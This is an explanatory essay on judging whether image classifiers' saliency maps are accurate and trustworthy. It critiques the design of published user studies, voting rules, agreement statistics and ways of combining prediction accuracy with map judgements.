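Under rule 1, if the network mislabels a husky as a wolf, the evaluator draws the map for "wolf" and checks whether it lies on the husky. The numbers in rules 2 to 4 are conventions, and no experiment shows that three quarters is better than two thirds. The quarter that may fall outside the outline allows for the blur of Grad-CAM maps. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with one half and nine tenths to see how much the result depends on this threshold. If nobody has time to draw outlines, the evaluator can overlay the kept area on the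 photograph so that users can apply rule 4 by eye.

Under these rules, both marmot maps pass. The map of the husky's face, with a share of 1.00 on the dog, and the map of the whole husky with some snow, with 0.80, also pass. The map of the snow around the paws fails with 0.20. The map on the water beside the rowing boat fails unless someone listed water as useful context for boats, in which case the list shows who made that decision and when. The map on the doctor's face passes rule 4 but fails rule 5 if the evaluator thought to write down "white coat" and "stethoscope" before seeing the map.

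## Asking users to judge the maps

A program can apply most of these rules once somebody has drawn the outlines. The 2020 definition, however, relies on users' judgment, which can change with the wording of a question or the colours of a map even if the network stays the same.

### The 2020 experiment

Halliwell and Lecue asked 29 users to compare different networks' saliency maps for randomly drawn test images. For each image, users saw the original photograph and one map per network, and chose the map that best highlighted the true class. For a marmot, the question would be "Which image best highlights the marmot in the original image". Users could also answer "Can't distinguish" or "They look the same".

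Because the question names the true class, users only have to find the object and see which map covers it best. They can do this without learning anything about the network, including what label it gave or why. If someone coloured in the marmot by hand and included the result among the saliency maps, it would probably win almost every vote, although no network had produced it.

The question also has users compare maps, although the definition applies to each map on its own. If one map covers only water and another covers water and a corner of the boat, users should choose the second, even though it is still a poor map. If both maps cover the marmot well, users should answer "They look the same". Halliwell and Lecue included this and the other extra answer for cases where no map is convincing, so the same answer can describe two good maps or two bad ones. In their results, they accordingly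 describe the winning maps as more accurate than the ordinary network's maps.

Halliwell and Lecue do not report how many images they used, whether every user judged every image, or how they turned the votes into a verdict. The widths of their confidence intervals are consistent with about 50 images for each of two comparisons, one for the network retrained with Grad-CAM and one for the network retrained with Guided Grad-CAM. The voting rule is harder to infer. Suppose 12 of the 29 users prefer the retrained network's map, 9 prefer the ordinary network's, and 8 say the two maps look the same. The retrained network wins if it only needs the most votes, but not if it needs a majority.

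### Who judges, and which images

Almost anyone can tell whether a saliency map covers a dog, but many ImageNet classes are more obscure. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested a saliency method that divides an image into shapes and estimates how much each one contributed to the label. They added a familiar category to each class name, such as "Schipperke (Dog)" or "Titi (Monkey)", so that participants could find the object. The category is enough to judge whether the map is in the right place, but somebody who knows only that a schipperke is a dog can't tell whether the map marks what distinguishes the breed. To have users judge that, the evaluator has to give them a list of distinguishing parts or find judges who know the breed.

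Lay judges can also be wrong about what a map should highlight. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, asked 33 people, most with only basic knowledge of art history, to judge saliency maps of paintings. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often mistook the women supporting Christ's head and feet for the Virgin Mary. In a painting of a goldsmith's shop, far fewer marked the red wedding girdle on the ledge than the belt around a woman's hips. Participants could therefore have preferred a map that highlighted the wrong part of a painting to one that highlighted the right part.

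Expertise had little effect on the rankings. People with basic knowledge favoured one method and those with more knowledge slightly favoured another, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about a dozen people in the more knowledgeable group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. An evaluator can check whether expertise matters by first having two or three specialists judge 30 of the maps. If their verdicts match those of lay judges, lay judges can assess the rest.

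Researchers can recruit many judges online, but it is hard to know how carefully they work. *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of explanations drawn as sketches, recruited 466 people from the platform Prolific. All had approval rates above 97% on earlier tasks, yet only 176 passed the study's own screening. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues instead trained 24 annotators, following a protocol that a psychologist had helped to develop, and monitored them throughout. Training should make the judgements more consistent, but it also makes the judges less like the ordinary users in the 2020 definition. A study of how a hospital's doctors will react to the maps should use doctors from that hospital as judges. Trained annotators are the better choice for finding where the maps are misleading.

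The images should be a random sample of the test set, as they were in 2020, because the evaluator wants to know what share of all images has an accurate map. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, instead chose 50 photographs that each contained at least two different objects. An accurate map of such a photograph has to pick out the right object, whereas almost any map that highlights the centre will pass for a portrait of a single dog. The set is therefore good for comparing saliency methods, but its pass rate would not estimate the rate for ordinary test images. An evaluator can use both kinds of set and report the results separately.

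Adding images usually helps more than adding judges per image. If 29 people all judge the same 50 images, they cast 1,450 votes. With five judges per image, the same number of votes would cover 290 images. For a pass rate near 50%, this would reduce the 95% margin of error from about 14 percentage points to about 6, although each verdict would depend on fewer people.

### What the judges see

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) displayed the same saliency maps in two ways. The familiar "jet" display lays colours over the photograph, from red for the most important pixels through green to blue for the least. These colours can clash with those of the photograph, and the unimportant regions stay visible and may attract the eye. The other display blurred the photograph wherever the map's values were low. This leaves part of the photograph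 sharp, which helps people recognise the object whether or not the map is informative. *SketchXplain* likewise objects that a display combining the map with the photograph, though easier to use, leaks information from the photograph.

The range of the colour scale matters as well. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats it as something to control, along with the map's level of detail and the shape of the object. If the scale runs from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a value $v$ gets the colour at position

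$$\frac{v-p_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 set to the end of the scale. Suppose a map of a husky has values of 0.3 on the snow, 0.5 on the body and 0.9 on the head. On a scale from 0 to 1, the snow gets a visible tint. On a scale from 0.4 to 0.8, the positions are 0 for the snow, 0.25 for the body and 1 for the head, so the snow looks irrelevant and the head stands out. A judge could reject the map on the wider scale and approve it on the narrower one.

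People may also prefer maps that look tidy. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that methods that reduce the network's activation maps to a few main components tended to get better and more consistent ratings. They suggest this removes confusing artefacts. But a detail that looks like an artefact may be something the network used, so a tidier map isn't necessarily more faithful. An evaluator comparing two networks should therefore use the same saliency method, smoothing and colour scale for both. Showing users a tenth of the maps again in a different display style would reveal how many of their verdicts depend on the display.

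The judges should not know which network produced a map, particularly when the people running the study invented one of the networks. The position of the maps should vary at random. If the retrained network's map is always on the right, judges who tend to choose the right-hand picture will make that network seem better. Schneider randomised the order of the tasks and the order of the maps for each participant. Practice can also change people's answers over a long session. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), a study in which people labelled images by shape and by texture, tested for this by having eleven participants do the two parts in reverse order.

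It is also better to hide whether the network's label was right. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that saliency maps led people to assume the AI was correct even when it was wrong. An obviously wrong label could also plausibly make people judge the map more harshly, which would move images from Case 2 (wrong label, accurate map) to Case 4 (wrong label, inaccurate map) for reasons unrelated to the map.

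Attention checks catch people who click without looking. Bilgiç and colleagues gave each participant 31 maps, one of which matched its object so well that the answer was obvious. They excluded anyone who got it wrong, and 98% of the 200 participants passed. There were three possible answers, so a person clicking at random would pass a third of the time. If only random clickers failed, the 2% who failed were two thirds of them and another 1% of participants remained in the data, which is a small problem. A study with yes-or-no questions also needs an obviously bad map, because someone who always clicks "yes" would pass a check that uses only an obviously good one.

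### Choosing, ranking, guessing and rating

Choosing between maps, the format of the 2020 experiment, is quick and needs little explanation. Prabhakaran and colleagues showed participants a photograph, its correct label and four maps, and asked "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" Participants could choose one or two maps, and the researchers told them to avoid maps that highlighted too much. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, a related method called SHAP-BPT in 24.6%, and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. These shares add up to 99.9%, which leaves no room for the fourth method, PartitionSHAP, or for trials in which people chose two maps. The preference for MorphoSHAP may well be real, but it is unclear what total the percentages are based on.

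The same participants had first tried to recognise objects from the maps. They saw one map and a version of the photograph that showed only the most important region, and chose between four classes and "Not sure". They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with SHAP-BPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. Grad-CAM did best here despite having the lowest of the three reported preference shares, even though the visible area was always the size of MorphoSHAP's most important shape, which could have favoured MorphoSHAP. The question about the "clearest and most accurate" maps combines two qualities, so participants may have preferred some maps for their crisp outlines rather than their accuracy.

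Asking users to choose between saliency maps can show which map they prefer in a given display, but not whether that map is accurate. The result can also change when a map is added to or removed from the comparison.

Schneider showed participants seven artworks, with two targets for each, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched", and had them mark the relevant regions with the mouse before they saw any saliency maps. They then ranked seven maps by how well each matched the regions they had marked. The maps came from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Three methods, CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM, ranked highest on average, while Grad-CAM and two of its variants came near the bottom. A separate automatic test on nearly 2,000 artworks gave similar results. A program drew boxes around the high values in each map, and these matched the annotated boxes best for CLIP Surgery and second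 best for LeGrad.

Marking the object first makes it harder for an attractive map to change a participant's idea of where it is. It also helps explain disagreements, because two participants who mark different women as the Virgin Mary will rank the maps differently even if both judge carefully. But rankings are relative, so one map comes first even if all seven are bad. The task is also tiring. Nearly 9% of the rankings were incomplete, and Schneider filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

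In the guessing format, the judge does not know what the map is supposed to show, which makes it a demanding test of whether the map conveys anything. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version of it to compare Grad-CAM with older methods. Bilgiç and colleagues used it to study a fault in models like CLIP, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Related words have similar lists, so if "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.6, the map for "cat" in a picture of a dog contains the map for "dog" at 0.6 times its strength. They propose orthogonal semantic projection, which removes what a word shares with related words before computing the map.

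Participants saw maps made with or without the projection step and answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" They could name either of two objects in the photograph or choose "None of them", which was correct when the word referred to something not in the photograph. They identified the target more often and were more confident in their answers when the maps were made with the projection. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

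When users correctly guess the object from a saliency map, their guess shows that the map points to that object rather than another, which a vote for the "best" map does not show. But a correct guess does not show that the network relied on the object. A wrong guess is also ambiguous. If the map highlights the water around a boat, people will guess "lake" whether the network relied on the water or the saliency method highlighted the wrong pixels. Guessing what a map depicts is a different task from predicting what the network will do with a new image.

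Rating each map separately comes closest to the 2020 definition, because a map can pass or fail without being compared with another. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods. Their annotators answered six questions on a scale, because an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, a map that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat" may be easy to understand but make no sense as an explanation. One question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" Others were about trust, ease of understanding, and how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image.

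On most of these questions, saliency maps scored better than explanations that list named concepts. Unlike the 2020 question, the question about consistency is about the class the network predicted. But people answer it by comparing the map with their own reasoning, which is almost the definition of plausibility. Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4. The evaluator still has to decide which score counts as accurate.

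### Turning votes into a verdict

Kazmierczak and colleagues collected five votes per question and used the most common score. This can give odd results when people disagree. If the votes are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the most common score is 1, although three of the five judges gave a 3 or more. The middle score, 3, describes the group better.

With yes-or-no votes, the evaluator has to choose how many approvals a map needs. The table shows invented votes from five judges on six maps from the earlier examples. The last column shows how many of the ten possible pairs of judges gave the same answer.

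| Map | Accurate | Inaccurate | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky's face | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Whole husky, with some snow | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Marmot's face | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Doctor's face | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Snow around the husky's paws | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Water beside the boat | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If a map needs three approvals to count as accurate, four of the six maps pass, or 67%. If it needs four, only two pass, or 33%. The choice of rule can therefore double the share of accurate maps, so readers can't interpret the result of a study that doesn't report its rule.

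Fleiss' kappa measures how far the judges agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, 40 of the 60 pairs agree, so the observed agreement $\bar{P}$ is 0.667. Of the 30 votes, 16 are "accurate" and 14 "inaccurate", which are shares of 0.533 and 0.467. Two votes drawn at random with these shares would match with a probability of $P_e$ = 0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502. Kappa is then

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.667-0.502}{1-0.502}\approx 0.33$$

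This is low compared with the 0.60 that radiologists in *CheXthought* reached on lung lesions. The table shows that the judges agree about the water and the husky's face but disagree about the marmot's and the doctor's faces, which suggests that some of them expect a map to cover the whole object or a distinguishing part. Clearer instructions would help more than additional judges.

Kappa can mislead when almost every map passes. Suppose all five judges approve five maps out of six, and four of them approve the sixth. Then 56 of the 60 pairs of votes on the same map agree, or 93%. But 29 of the 30 votes are approvals, so the agreement expected by chance is 93.6%, and kappa is about −0.03. The maps vary too little to show whether the judges can tell good ones from bad, so the low kappa doesn't mean they judged badly. Evaluators should report the percentage of agreeing pairs along with kappa.

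Kendall's W is the usual measure of agreement between rankings. It is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. In Schneider's study it was 0.83 for the flowers in a painting by Monet and 0.71 for the snake in *Adam and Eve*, but low for "lustful", a target with no obvious location. It was 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, which has three left feet, one of them severed. Participants agreed fairly well on the maps for this painting, but they probably noticed only the most prominent foot, and the maps should have shown all three.

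### A model question

The following item presents the rules from the previous section to a judge, who does the marking and gives a separate verdict on each map. The example is a photograph of a husky.

1. The judge sees only the photograph. "Draw a line around the husky (a sled dog). If you can't find it, choose 'Unclear'."
2. The map's kept area appears on the photograph. "A program sorted this picture into a class. The marked area is a saliency map's answer to the question 'Why this label?' Is at least three quarters of the marked area on the husky? Yes / No / Can't tell."
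3. If the class has a list of distinguishing parts: "Does the marked area include the husky's eyes or ears? Yes / No / Can't tell."
4. If the answer to question 2 is "No": "What does the marked area mostly cover?"

The judge never learns which label the program chose, so a wrong label can't affect the verdict. The "can't tell" option keeps uncertainty separate from rejection. *ConEx* (2026) used a similar design, in which 58 participants could match a highlighted concept to up to three candidates or abstain. The last question helps with repairs because ten answers of "snow", for example, point to a likely spurious cue.

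Five people judge each map, and the map counts as accurate if at least four answer "Yes" to question 2 and, where it applies, question 3. The evaluator also publishes the result when three out of five is enough. Some of the maps should be decoys: one that marks exactly the area of the husky, one that marks empty sky, and the copies moved to the centre of the image under rule 7.

### Faults in published studies

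Some studies report inconsistent numbers. Prabhakaran and colleagues report 43 participants in most places and 42 in one. At 20 images each, they would have completed 860 or 840 trials, but the paper reports 976. Bilgiç and colleagues write that four participants saw each of their 50 images. But 200 people judged 30 maps each, excluding the attention check, which makes 6,000 judgements of 1,500 maps, or four per map and 120 per image. This looks like a wording error and does not affect the result. The discrepancy in the MorphoSHAP study is harder to explain.

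A claim may also go further than the statistical test behind it. Prabhakaran and colleagues call MorphoSHAP the fastest method for users, with a median of 6.78 seconds per image, but their own test found no significant effect of the method on time. They did find a significant effect on accuracy, but this shows only that accuracy differed between some of the methods. It doesn't show that MorphoSHAP was the most accurate, since Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy.

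Many analyses treat votes from one person as if they came from different people. Somebody who likes crisp outlines may choose the crisp map 20 times, which is closer to one opinion than to 20. The degrees of freedom in Bilgiç and colleagues' analysis suggest that it counted ten scores from each of 196 people as 1,960 independent scores. The differences they found are probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but a narrow win might not. A safer approach is to calculate one result per person and compare those, or to use a model that allows for differences between people and between images.

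Finally, the name of a result may not match the question participants answered. Bilgiç and colleagues report "trust" scores, but their participants rated how well the map helped them understand the correct answer. Halliwell and Lecue conclude that their method increases user trust, but they asked the 29 users which image best highlighted the object.

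## Combining prediction accuracy and map judgements into one result

After the judges give a verdict on a map, the evaluator checks whether the network labelled the same image correctly and assigns the image to one of the four cases. Cases 1 and 3 contain the correctly labelled images, so their combined share is the prediction accuracy. The combined share of Cases 1 and 2 is the share of accurate maps, and Case 1 alone gives the share of images with both a correct label and an accurate map. Images without a clear verdict need to be reported separately, because dropping them changes every percentage.

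### The 2020 results for VGG-16

Halliwell and Lecue compared an ordinary VGG-16, the baseline, with two copies retrained with a loss that takes the saliency map into account. They used Grad-CAM maps to retrain one copy and Guided Grad-CAM maps to retrain the other. The baseline correctly labelled 66% of the images in the user experiment (95% confidence interval 56% to 75%), and each retrained network correctly labelled 70% (61% to 78%). The baseline appears twice in the table because the paper reports a separate comparison with each copy.

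| Case | Baseline | Retrained, Grad-CAM | Baseline | Retrained, Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right label, accurate map | 18% | 44% | 16% | 50% |
| 2: wrong label, accurate map | 16% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 3: right label, inaccurate map | 44% | 22% | 48% | 18% |
| 4: wrong label, inaccurate map | 16% | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| No verdict (remainder) | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The last line is not in the paper. The four cases add up to 94% in every column, and the missing 6% are probably images for which users could not choose between the maps.

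The joint share rose from 18% to 44% with Grad-CAM and from 16% to 50% with Guided Grad-CAM. Almost all of this increase came from more maps being judged accurate. In the Grad-CAM comparison, the share of images with correct labels (Cases 1 and 3) rose only from 62% to 66%, while the share of those correctly labelled images that also had an accurate map rose from 29% (18 in 62) to 67% (44 in 66). The result therefore depends on what users meant when they preferred a map, and on how the paper converted their preferences into "accurate" and "inaccurate".

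### An accurate map was one that beat its rival

Adding up the cases for each network gives the following totals.

| Comparison | Retrained map accurate | Baseline map inaccurate | Retrained map inaccurate | Baseline map accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44 + 16 = 60% | 44 + 16 = 60% | 22 + 12 = 34% | 18 + 16 = 34% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 50 + 18 = 68% | 48 + 20 = 68% | 18 + 8 = 26% | 16 + 10 = 26% |

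The retrained network's map is accurate exactly as often as the baseline's map is inaccurate, and vice versa. If users had judged each map separately, some images would have had two good maps and others two bad ones, and the totals would have matched only by coincidence. The map users preferred probably counted as accurate and the other as inaccurate, which fits the paper's description of the winning maps as more accurate "relative to the baseline".

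The table therefore compares the two networks without showing whether either is trustworthy. In the Grad-CAM comparison, users preferred the retrained network's map in 60% of the images and the baseline's in 34%. The totals could have been the same if both networks' maps were almost perfect or if both were almost all background. Halliwell and Lecue conclude that the baseline's maps were inaccurate and that the baseline is not trustworthy, but users' preference for the other network's maps cannot establish either claim.

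The same problem affects the finding that Case 3 was the baseline's most common failure. A network that labels most images correctly and loses most of the votes will have many images in Case 3 whatever its maps look like. In the Grad-CAM comparison, 94% of the images had a verdict, including 60% where the baseline lost and 62% where it had the right label. If the votes were unrelated to the labels, about 40% of the images (60 × 62 / 94) would fall in Case 3, compared with the 44% that the paper reports.

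### How much chance could explain

An estimate of the sample sizes follows from the 2020 paper's confidence intervals. For a share $p$ of $n$ images, the usual 95% margin is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The interval for the baseline's accuracy of 66% has a margin of about 9.5 points, which gives $n$ = 3.84 × 0.66 × 0.34 / 0.095², or about 95. The interval for the joint share of 44% runs from 30% to 58%, a margin of 14 points, which gives an $n$ of about 48. Allowing for rounding, the study probably used 100 images for accuracy and 50 for each comparison of maps. All sixteen shares are even percentages, as they would have to be with 50 images. The interval for the 8% in Case 4 does not fit, because its printed upper limit is 20% and the formula gives about 16%. This may be a typing error.

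On 100 images, the baseline gave 66 right labels and each retrained network gave 70, and the remaining calculations in this part assume these numbers. The overlapping intervals do not show whether the difference is real, because the networks labelled the same images and only the images on which they disagree matter. At best, a retrained network corrected four of the baseline's errors and made no new ones. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125. Any other combination that produces a gain of four is weaker evidence. For example, five corrections and one new error give a probability of 0.22. The gain in accuracy is therefore not statistically significant, whichever labels changed. Precision and recall also rose by about five points, but they add little because they come from the same labels.

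A sign test does the same for the maps. With 50 images, the retrained Grad-CAM network won on 30 and lost on 17, leaving three without a verdict. If users had no real preference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{17}\binom{47}{k}\frac{1}{2^{47}} \approx 0.08$$

For Guided Grad-CAM the split is 34 to 13, and $p$ is about 0.003. The preference for the Guided Grad-CAM network is hard to attribute to chance, while the evidence for the Grad-CAM network is only suggestive. If seven of the Grad-CAM network's 30 wins had gone to the baseline instead, the baseline would have won 24 to 23.

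The sign test leaves out the undecided images and treats the rest as independent. It counts a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. It tests whether the same 29 users would have the same preference on other images, but it can't show whether other users would agree with them.

The table also offers weak evidence on whether better maps and better labels went together. On the 30 images where users preferred the Grad-CAM network's map, it and the baseline each had 22 right labels. On the 17 where users preferred the baseline's map, the Grad-CAM network had 11 right labels and the baseline had 9. The Grad-CAM network's net gain of two labels therefore came entirely from images where users preferred the baseline's map. These numbers are far too small for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that moving the map onto the object corrected the label.

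### The same table with absolute judgements

An evaluator who wants to know how good a network is, rather than which of two is better, has to judge each map against a fixed standard. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the standard the ImageNet competition used for locating objects. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right and the box around the object had an IoU above 0.5 with an annotated box. Competitors could submit five answers per image. The organisers removed 3.5% of the images because the objects in them were too ambiguous to locate individually.

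Selvaraju and colleagues applied this rule to an unmodified VGG-16, drawing a box around the largest region where the Grad-CAM map exceeded 15% of its maximum. With one answer per image, the network labelled 69.6% of images correctly, and 43.5% had both a correct label and a good enough box. The same type of network had joint shares of 18% and 16% in 2020. The two standards differ in several ways, since a box has to match the whole object and users may accept less. But much of the gap probably comes from the voting rule, which counts a well-placed map as inaccurate if users prefer the other one.

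People can make absolute judgements too. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, sorted 750 test photographs into the same four cases, for networks that label a person as a man or a woman. Three annotators judged whether the highlighted area of each map contained the details needed to classify the person, and whether it contained unrelated details, such as a bicycle. A map passed if a majority found that it contained the needed details and no unrelated ones. The table compares a network trained only on labels with one also trained on maps corrected by hand.

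| Case | Labels only | Labels and corrected maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1: right label, reasonable map | 306 (40.8%) | 518 (69.1%) |
| 2: wrong label, reasonable map | 33 (4.4%) | 94 (12.5%) |
| 3: right label, unreasonable map | 310 (41.3%) | 104 (13.9%) |
| 4: wrong label, unreasonable map | 101 (13.5%) | 34 (4.5%) |

The annotators accepted 45.2% of the first network's maps and 81.6% of the second's. Each figure can describe its network by itself, because the two add up to more than 100% and so can't come from choosing one network's map over the other's each time. But the annotators saw four networks' maps for each photograph, in random order, so comparing them may have influenced their judgements. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa between 0.75 and 0.8 for each pair.

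As in the 2020 study, the joint share rose steeply while the accuracy hardly moved, from 82.1% to 82.9%. The larger sample also shows a side effect, which is that wrong labels came with reasonable maps more often. Annotators found the map reasonable for 33 of the first network's 134 errors (25%) and for 94 of the second network's 128 errors (73%). An engineer might welcome this, because the network now seems to look at the person even when it gets the label wrong, but it makes a reasonable map a weaker sign of a right label for somebody who relies on the map to catch mistakes. With the first network, 90% of the labels with a reasonable map were right, against 75% of those with an unreasonable one. With the second network, the figures were 85% and 75%.

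Case 2 is also the only case where neither of the retrained networks in the 2020 study beat the baseline. The figures from Gao and colleagues suggest why it is hard to avoid. If training improves the maps for all images but leaves most of the errors uncorrected, those errors move from Case 4 to Case 2. An evaluator should read Cases 2 and 4 together and report the share of errors that have an approved map.

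### Why two averages are not enough

If a study reports only accuracy and the share of accurate maps, without the four cases, readers can't tell whether right labels and accurate maps occur on the same images. The table shows three invented networks, each tested on 100 images.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (joint share) | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
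| Case 3 | 10 | 30 | 48 |
| Case 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right labels | 80 | 80 | 98 |
| Accurate maps | 70 | 70 | 52 |
| Average of the two | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Networks A and B have the same accuracy and the same share of accurate maps. But all of A's wrong labels come with inaccurate maps, which a user can take as a warning. B's inaccurate maps all come with correct labels, so they might make a user doubt those labels, while its wrong labels all come with accurate maps. The joint share, meaning the share of images with both a correct label and an accurate map, is 70% for A and 50% for B.

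If $a$ is the accuracy and $m$ the share of accurate maps, the joint share $J$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\;a+m-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\;\min(a,m)$$

For A and B this range is 0.5 to 0.7, with one network at each end. If labels and maps were unrelated, $J$ would be $a \times m$, or 0.56. The second network of Gao and colleagues had a joint share of 69.1%, compared with the 67.7% expected if labels and maps were unrelated. Its labels and maps were therefore only loosely related, which can't be determined from the two averages alone.

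### Three ways to reach a verdict

The 2020 definition does not specify how to combine prediction accuracy with map judgements. An evaluator could set a minimum for each, compare networks by the share of images that satisfy both criteria, or calculate a weighted score.

Setting separate minimums for labels and maps is closest to the wording, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. With minimums of 75% for labels and 65% for maps, networks A and B pass and C fails. However, this method gives A and B the same result, and a network that just misses one minimum fails no matter how well it does on the other.

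The joint share requires the prediction and the map to both be right for the same image, which fits the definition well, but different faults can produce the same score. Networks B and C both score 50%, although B mislabels ten times as many images as C. A higher joint share may also come from more accurate classification alone. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a study of methods that locate objects without training on boxes, raises this objection to the ImageNet rule. Among the networks it tested on a set of bird photographs, classification accuracy ranged from 26.8% to 74.5%, so a ranking by joint score could largely reflect which networks classified best. The paper recommends measuring location separately, with the true class given.

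Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, compared Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with CAM, an older method that requires changing the network's architecture. Grad-CAM had the higher joint share, meaning the share of images with both a correct label and an accurate box, at 43.5% against 42.8%. But the original network labelled 69.6% of the images correctly, while the network altered for CAM labelled 66.6% correctly. Among correctly labelled images, 64.3% of CAM's boxes were accurate, against 62.5% of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's small lead therefore came from the network's better labels. This is a reason to report the accuracy and the share of accurate maps alongside the joint share, and to compare maps on all images when judging the maps alone.

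A weighted score, $w\,a + (1-w)\,m$, is the most convenient method for ranking many networks, but it is also the hardest to justify. With equal weights, the three invented networks all score 75. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, C ranks first with 84.2 and the others score 77. With a weight of 0.3, C ranks last with 65.8 and the others score 73. A and B score the same at every weight because the score uses only the averages, which are equal for the two networks.

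A combined score makes more sense if it can be checked against something else. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, rate programs that generate images. For each program they train a network to tell its images from real photographs, and calculate

$$\text{score} = a + a^{100}(1-s)$$

where $a$ is the network's accuracy and $s$ the typical strength of its saliency maps. The exponent makes the maps almost irrelevant unless the accuracy is close to perfect: $a^{100}$ is 0.37 for an accuracy of 99% and 0.006 for 95%. They also multiply $s$ by 10 for one type of network and by 0.1 for another.

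Ristori and colleagues could test these seemingly arbitrary choices by comparing the scores with how often people fail to tell the program's images from real ones. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.96 on four datasets, so programs with high scores fooled people less often. It was much weaker when they made the maps with Grad-CAM and similar methods. The 2020 definition can't be tested this way because nobody has an independent score for how trustworthy a network is, so the weights would only express the evaluator's opinion.

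### When trust rises and accuracy falls

In the 2020 study and Gao and colleagues' study, the maps improved and accuracy rose slightly or stayed level, so any sensible rule would favour the new network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report a harder case in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They wanted to make plain gradient maps, which are often noisy, tidier and more stable, so that adding a little noise to a photograph would not change its map much.

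They first worked out what makes these maps unstable in a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $H$ a smooth function. If $x$ changes to $x'$, the change in the gradient map is at most

$$\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The term $\sup|H''|$ is the maximum rate at which the slope of $H$ changes. A score whose slope changes abruptly can therefore have very different maps for nearly identical images. The tested networks have many layers, so the formula motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

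The method begins with adversarial training. For each group of training images, the program looks for the small change $\delta$ to the pixels that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by at most $\epsilon$ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search took 40 steps. Bhusal and colleagues also added a smoothing block after the network's first block. The smoothing block slightly blurs every activation map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps.

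The study compared three networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes): an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with both adversarial training and smoothing. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. It also made them more stable when the image changed, but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing restored part of this lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10.

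For the user study, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map from each of the three networks. They did not know which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

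| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

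The trust rating rose by more than a point, but only from distrust to slightly above the neutral 3. Nearly all of the increase came from adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy by ten points on the two datasets in the user study. Smoothing added 0.06, which is too small a difference to matter in practice, although Bhusal and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for it.

Given the reported means and spreads, the main test results correspond to about 400 ratings per network, but 65 people rating 20 images should have produced 1,300. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the gap between the ordinary network and the other two is so large.

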